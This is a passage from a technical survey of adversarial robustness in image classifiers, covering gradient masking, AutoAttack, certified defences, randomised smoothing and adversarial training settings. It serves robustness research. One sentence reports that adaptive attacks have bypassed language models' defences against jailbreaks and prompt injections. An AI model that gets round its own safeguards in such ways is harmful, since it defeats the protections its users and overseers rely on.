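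$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Each step is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still works. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker counters this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long optimisation on every input, which is equivalent to adding a very large number of layers to the network. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the optimisation by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

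Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had chosen. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its creators had not intended it as a defence. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

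One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The original evaluation had already suggested that its full-access attack was weak, because adversarial examples transferred from another network, which require no access to the model, lowered accuracy further, to 67%.

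This is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
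- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They caution that the list may not catch every case.

Masking can also appear by chance in a method that usually works. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds:

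| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone who relied on PGD would have picked the second network, which is only about half as robust as the first. Li and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the gradient attack used in training. To detect this, they measure how much further the loss could rise, on a straight-line approximation, from the point $x^k$ where the attack stopped:

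$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;(x+\delta-x^k)\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y).$$

The value is zero if no allowed change would help the attack, and large if the attack got stuck on a rugged loss surface. In the masked run, the value rose sharply during training, while PGD accuracy changed only slightly.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give reliable results without adjustment for each model. It runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

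The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the point with the highest loss. The large early steps explore the whole allowed set, and the smaller later steps refine the result.

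The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss, because cross-entropy fails on very confident networks. Suppose that a network's three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no answer, but it lowers the probability of the second class to about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero as well. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores). For a correctly classified image with scores in descending order $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)},\dots$, its basic form is

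$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} ,$$

which equals −0.4 in the example both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

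Croce and Hein combined these attacks because each fails badly on some networks. The table gives their results for four CIFAR-10 networks, from Mądry et al., Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al., under an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
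| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Even when the attacks do about equally well, they succeed on different images, so robust accuracy against all of them combined can be lower than against any single one. Across 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, where its result was within 0.03 points of the paper's. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

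### What RobustBench records

RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard test. For each network it lists the architecture, whether training used extra data, the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy any evaluation has found. Each leaderboard has a fixed norm and budget. On ImageNet the L-infinity budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

Croce and colleagues explain that the benchmark accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack can test reliably. A classifier must generally have non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the kinds of defence in which Athalye and colleagues found obfuscated gradients. They also exclude some legitimate methods, since randomness can provide real robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard.

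AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for networks that satisfy the rules. The accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. Such a result calls for an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence after its details are final.

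Any defence outside the rules must also be tested with a thorough adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken them all, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot be automated. More recent work supports this conclusion. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites a finding that software computed incorrect gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, and reports that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have also bypassed language models' defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections.

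### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with such a proof. As *LiST* (2026) sets out, the two kinds of measurement enclose the true value:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

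The gap between proven robust accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very narrow. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. No future attack within that budget can lower its accuracy by more than a further 0.64 percentage points. For most networks the gap is much wider, and a low certified accuracy may be due more to the limits of the proof method than to the network's vulnerability.

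One way to certify robustness is to prove a bound on how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. The CLEVER score relies on the same kind of bound but estimates it from samples, so it is not a certificate. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid bound for the whole network, but it is often far too large. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024, even if no difference is doubled at every layer.

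Designers can keep the product tight by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so have a limit of exactly 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their review of ten years of such networks, that the certificate then takes no more computation than an ordinary classification. But the constraint also makes it harder for a network to separate the classes by the wide margin that the certificate needs.

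### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for a network of any design. It starts with a base classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each input value. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the top class $A$ for a noisy copy of $x$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 length below

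$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$ except $p_A$, so it must cover the worst possible classifier with that value. Suppose an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, which moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the region where $f$ answers $A$ contains a share $p_A$ of the old cloud but as little as possible of the new one, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratio of new to old probability density. For normal noise, this ratio depends only on a point's position along $\delta$, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

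To contain a share $p_A$ of the old cloud, that boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ beyond $x$ in the direction of the attack. After the move it is closer to the centre by $\|\delta\|_2$, and the probability of $A$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class $A$ keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which requires the expression in brackets to be positive. Rearranging gives $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

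With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the inverse normal function gives 1.28, and the radius is about 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the probability of $A$ to 61% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%. The same radius is valid with more than two classes, because the other classes share the remaining 10%. The radius can be larger if the runner-up is known to have less than 10%.

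The guarantee covers only the L2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers changing every value by the same amount only up to $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 3/255. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 is well beyond that. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, and it doesn't ensure that the prediction is correct.

The certified radius is also slightly uncertain, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies, but the classifier abstains if the vote is too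 close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain.

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images show the cost:

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

The loss of accuracy may also be uneven. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work in which smoothing shrank the decision regions and made accuracy differ between classes. Smoothing's results depend heavily on how well the base classifier handles noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) identifies poor performance on noisy images as the main practical weakness, and studies a version that removes the noise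 with a diffusion model before classifying.

Most earlier networks with built-in limits had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained ImageNet networks with one to two billion by updating the orthogonal matrices directly, which avoids the computationally heavy conversions of earlier methods. They report the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a gain of up to 8% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1. The ImageNet gain is over earlier networks of the same type, so it does not show whether the method beats smoothing. Unlike smoothing's certificates, these involve no sampling error. Brau and colleagues describe the gap between such guarantees and robustness under attack as narrowing, but it has not closed.

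### Comparing two tuned models

Suppose a team wants to know which of two learning rates produces a more robust network. It must test both versions under the same norm and perturbation budget, which it should choose before seeing any results. A ranking under one norm may not hold under another. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 defended models and nine types of attack in which every model did worse than random guessing when it had to withstand all the attacks at once.

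Both versions must be tested with the same attack, but the comparison is fair only if the attack works equally well on both. In Li and colleagues' experiment, testing two networks with the same ten steps of PGD ranked them in the wrong order. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also stresses how sensitive results are to an attack's configuration. The team should run AutoAttack on both versions, look for the warning signs of masking, and design an adaptive attack if any appear. It should not use a short PGD test to choose which stage of training to keep, because that favours stages at which masking is strong.

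Versions of a model should be compared at about equal clean accuracy, or the comparison should report both clean and robust accuracy. A version that gains two points of robust accuracy but loses six points of clean accuracy has traded one for the other and may not be an improvement. Comparing each version with an undefended network of the same architecture shows how much clean accuracy it lost. RobustBench doesn't supply these baselines, as *VanillaBench* points out.

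Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. When Li and colleagues repeated the TRADES training ten times with the settings in the table above, seven runs showed masking. With only one run per setting, a difference between settings could easily have been due to the random seed. The choice of test images also adds noise. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

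Finally, the team must test the version that people will use, including any step that prepares the input. Athalye and colleagues treat a defence that has changed since its evaluation as a new one that needs a new adaptive attack. The same applies if the team fine-tunes the network again or compresses it to run on a phone. Compression that rounds the weights or activations may change the decision boundary and may also mask the gradients, so the attacks should include adversarial examples computed on the uncompressed network.

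## Adversarial training and its settings

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences, and only two held up, both of them forms of adversarial training. The leading networks on RobustBench still use it. Its success depends on many settings, and a poor choice for one of them can lower robust accuracy by more than a new method raises it.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average worst-case loss:

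$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss low under that perturbation. The objective also measures robustness, because a low worst-case loss means that no allowed perturbation can make the model give the correct class a low probability.

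For a linear classifier with labels of ±1, the inner problem has an exact solution. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can lower the margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the training loss becomes

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big).$$

In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, an image with a margin of 0.6 has an ordinary loss of 0.44. A budget of 8/255 lowers the margin to −0.36 and raises the loss to 0.89, so a correctly classified image counts as an error during training. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the margin or by shrinking weights on pixels that contribute little to the margin.

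A deep network has no exact solution, so training approximates the maximum with PGD. One step of the basic method works as follows, using the attack settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, chose for CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255, starting from a random point within the budget of 8/255.
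3. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and update the network.

The last step treats the perturbations as fixed, although they depend on the network's weights. This gives the correct gradient if the attack has found a unique worst perturbation, because the maximum loss then changes with the weights at the same rate as the loss at that perturbation (Danskin's theorem). PGD, however, finds only an approximate maximum. The perturbations go out of date as the network changes, so every batch needs a new attack.

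### TRADES and its weight

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, a loss that separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_c p_c(x)\ln\frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(x+\delta)} .$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the clean and perturbed images produce the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. It doesn't involve the correct label, so it penalises any change in the network's output.

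Suppose that, with two classes, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, while another gives it 0.8 and 0.7. The clean losses are 0.105 and 0.223, and the divergences are 0.226 and 0.026. The more accurate network has the lower total loss if $\beta$ is below about 0.59, and the more stable one does above that. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary training loss. A very large $\beta$ favours a stable but useless network that gives almost the same probabilities for every image.

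Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of the weight on a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

| | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

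Clean accuracy fell by about two points, as expected, but robust accuracy hardly changed instead of rising, and it was lowest at the largest weight. The robust figures differ by at most 0.62 points, and the standard error for 10,000 test images is about 0.45, so the differences are too small to establish that 3 is the best weight for robustness. The results do suggest that larger weights lower this network's clean accuracy without improving robustness. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work had found 5 to be the best value for WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. TRADES can also mask gradients, as it did in seven of Li and colleagues' ten runs, so a weight that does well under PGD needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks.

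### Training budget and attack steps

Training with a larger perturbation budget makes the network give the same prediction over a larger region around each image. Fewer features are reliable across the whole region, so clean accuracy tends to fall. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a fixed budget of 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of three ImageNet networks by 20 to 25 points. Giving each training image its own budget raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7%, but lowered its robust accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. The attacks targeted random wrong classes, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

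The number and size of the attack steps determine how close the attack gets to the true maximum. Ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by 20/255, two and a half times the usual budget, which leaves the attack room to change direction. More steps make the attack stronger, but each needs another pass through the network.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, tested whether training needs strong attacks throughout. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, starting with a long stage on small images and finishing with a short one at full resolution. In the long stage, using three attack steps instead of one doubled the computation without improving final robust accuracy. The number of steps mattered more in the short stage:

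| Attack steps in the final stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

The second step added 1.7 points of robust accuracy, and the third added only 0.2. Without the final stage, the network trained on images of 112 by 112 pixels had a robust accuracy of 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

### The sudden failure of one-step training

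Training with a single gradient-sign step takes the least compute, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* to bring adversarial training to ImageNet. Their networks became robust to one-step attacks. Some classified adversarial examples more accurately than clean images, which Kurakin and colleagues attributed to "label leaking". The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label, which the network learns to use. High accuracy under the training attack can therefore result from label leaking rather than robustness.

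In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter described a more drastic failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. A one-step attack without a random start changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full budget, so training never covers smaller changes. The network can then learn a loss surface where the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless image, although damaging ones exist nearby. Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training could still work with a random start and a suitable step size, and that regular PGD checks would catch the collapse.

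Wang and colleagues' later results show that the collapse isn't inevitable. Their network trained with one step in both stages still had 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The budget was only 4/255, however, so one-step training may still be unsafe at 8/255.

### Weight decay, stopping time and weight averaging

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, which limits how steeply the scores can change and how closely the network can fit particular training images. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared basic settings on CIFAR-10 and found that a slightly different weight decay could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Published methods had used inconsistent values, and such a difference could outweigh the gain from a new method. Many earlier comparisons may therefore reflect differences in settings as much as in methods.

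Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that weight decay was the better defence because it worked under a wider range of conditions. In the linear loss above, adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin, whereas weight decay scales the margin down by shrinking $w$. Galloway and colleagues also found that the two could be combined, and later practice has combined them. Ordinary training commonly includes weight decay too, yet standard CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255.

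The best weight decay depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Bartoldson and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 with stochastic gradient descent, and Wu and colleagues used 0.5 with an optimiser called Lion. In both cases the learning rate multiplies the weight decay, so this thousandfold difference becomes only a twofold difference in how much each update directly shrinks the weights. At peak learning rates of 0.2 and 0.0001, the shrinkage is 0.01% and 0.005% respectively. The choice of optimiser can matter even more. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, compared with 94.35% with Lion, while a WideResNet did about equally well with either.

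When training stops matters because of robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaked partway through training and then declined, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. The network was learning to withstand perturbations of the training images in ways that did not generalize to new ones. Stopping near the peak matched the gains of almost all newer methods of the time. Pang and colleagues likewise cite benchmarks in which most proposed improvements helped less than early stopping.

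To find the peak, researchers set aside some training images, attack them after each pass through the data and keep the version of the model with the highest robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier recipe that used 1,024 such images and 40-step PGD. At an accuracy near 70%, an estimate from that many images has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but too large to pinpoint the best version.

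Large synthetic datasets have made early stopping less important. Wu and colleagues kept the last version of their network, even after 10,000 epochs (nominal passes through the data), and still obtained one of the best CIFAR-10 results. But a large gap between accuracy on training and test images remains. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured one leading WideResNet variant's accuracy at 93.44% on attacked training images and 73.87% on attacked test images. On clean images, the figures were 99.15% and 93.27%.

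Weight averaging smooths out the fluctuations that each new batch of perturbed images causes. Alongside the parameters $\theta$, the training program keeps a running average

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta,$$

and uses $\bar\theta$ for the final classifier. With the value of 0.995 that Bartoldson and colleagues chose for $\tau$, an update's share of the average halves after about 138 further updates. Wu and colleagues also averaged weights. Both groups used it as a standard part of the recipe, so their headline results don't show how much robust accuracy it adds.

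### Network size and extra data

Adversarial training can require a more complicated decision boundary than ordinary training, and therefore a larger network, because it has to keep the boundary out of a whole region around each image instead of only putting the image on the correct side. After 2,000 epochs, the smaller of Wu and colleagues' two transformers had 71.31% robust accuracy and the larger had 72.17%. Training the smaller one for 6,000 epochs helped slightly more than switching to the larger one, raising robust accuracy to 72.52%. The larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

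A wider network can be a poor use of computation if it leaves too little for training on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNet-82-8 with the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder, WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give the depth in layers and the width multiplier). Their network was half as wide and had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, but it trained on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the wider network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that a small change in architecture also made a significant difference to robustness. They replaced a first stage that cuts the image directly into patches with one built from convolutions.

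Extra data reduces robust overfitting by giving the network fewer chances to memorise each image. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so recent studies generate millions more with diffusion models. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in a 1,000-epoch run, with a pool of 50 million:

| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
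| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first row probably overstates the benefit, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, and a run on real images alone is the most likely to overfit. The last row shows that synthetic images can replace real ones almost entirely. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a network trained only on synthetic images.

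More training data doesn't guarantee robustness, which also depends on how a network learns from the data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and about 22 billion images. Attacks with one set of geometric masks succeeded 8% to 40% of the time against four models trained on 142 million images, and 21% to 56% of the time against four trained on 22 billion. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

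### Scaling and its predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and datasets could raise robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of 5 to 100 million images. One of their fitted formulas for the loss on test images has the form

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Both $E$ and $B$ depend on image quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance, a comparison between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match.

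The formula implies that the best network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. With good synthetic data and a hundred times more computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. Bartoldson and colleagues used these predictions to train a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record at the time.

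Even with perfect synthetic images, the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their record network used just over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extends almost a billion times beyond the largest run, and a small error in the fitted exponents would change it greatly. The estimate also applies to WideResNets and the training methods of the time, so a better method could follow a different curve.

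To find out why a limit might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network and showed people the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. The three raters, all from the research team, classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, the team put overall human accuracy at 90.46%. GPT-4, used as a fourth rater, scored 44.12% on the 2,629 images, or 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

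They judged 727 of the images invalid because fewer than two of the four raters chose the original label, and none chose it with high confidence. In 39% of these, the attack led the network and most of the raters to the same wrong answer, for instance by making a horse look like another animal. Such images break the requirement that an adversarial example leave the correct answer unchanged. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

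The raters' accuracy was about 25 points higher on the clean versions, but they still misclassified about 11% of them, so about 3 of the 9.5 points missing from the human score would remain without any attack. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may also be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on perturbations computed for one network. An attack on a more robust network would produce different perturbations, which might fool more people or fewer. The study still shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

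A high robustness score doesn't mean that a network groups images as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 others from RobustBench.

### Leading results

The best CIFAR-10 results are now several points above the 71.07% achieved by the top network in the older RobustBench table. All the figures below come from AutoAttack.

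| Test | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 95.49% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 78.86% | 62.12% |
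| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still found Amini and colleagues' networks at the top of RobustBench for all three tests, with no entry newer than 2024. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network is not the leaderboard's top entry, even though its result is almost 9 points higher. It has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images from the web, so its lead reflects its much larger scale. Most robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* matched each of 30 robust ImageNet models with a standard network of exactly the same architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower.

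Amini and colleagues' method, MeanSparse, changes networks after adversarial training has finished. It replaces small deviations from a channel's average activation $\mu$ with the average itself:

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the channel's standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets the width of the blocked range. The idea is that small deviations carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to manipulate. The method raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%.

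The blocked range has a gradient of zero, so the method masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They report that robustness also improved under black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack lowered the result only slightly. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but the 0.31-point lead over Wu and colleagues' transformer is too small to establish which network is more robust. The transformer is more than two points more accurate on clean images.

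### Other norms and budgets

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation it uses. For a linear classifier, an L-infinity budget penalises the sum of the absolute weights, while an L2 budget penalises their Euclidean length. For example, if one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel value and another puts 0.01 on each of 3,072 values, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can shift the first classifier's score by 0.03 and the second's by 0.96. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the shifts are 0.5 and 0.28. If both start with a margin of 0.4, the first withstands only the L-infinity attack and the second only the L2 attack.

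Protection can still extend partly to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against L-infinity perturbations, but it kept 70.4% accuracy under an L2 budget of 2. Under an L1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all changes, it kept only 46.7%. An L1 attacker can use the whole budget to change a few pixels completely. Training with tiny changes to every pixel does not cover such attacks.

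Training against several norms at once gives wider protection, but it may reduce accuracy on clean images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The network trained for L1 robustness correctly classifies 87.06% of clean test images, while the one trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations together correctly classifies 81.74%. Their training methods differed, so the number of norms may not explain the whole gap. Galloway and colleagues warned in 2018 that adversarial training tends to make a network more vulnerable to perturbations not included in the training.

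Protection may also weaken quickly beyond the training budget, because nothing in the objective constrains the network there. On ImageNet, for example, training with individual budgets did better than fixed-budget training against small perturbations but was 13 points worse at 16/255.

### The cost in computation

Each attack step runs the network forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the input gradient. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) therefore estimates training time by multiplying the ordinary time by the number of attack steps. That project used 53 machines in parallel, three of them backups, to make PGD training practical on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times the ordinary training time.

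Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for an update in ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at nine times that of an ordinary update. The multiple can be below ten because an attack step takes less compute than an ordinary update. In a rough count, a forward pass takes one unit and an ordinary backward pass takes two, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the parameters, so an ordinary update takes three. An attack step needs no parameter gradients, so it takes two units, and ten steps take 20. TRADES adds a forward pass for reference (one unit) and an update on both clean and perturbed images (six units), which brings the total to 27, or nine times an ordinary update.

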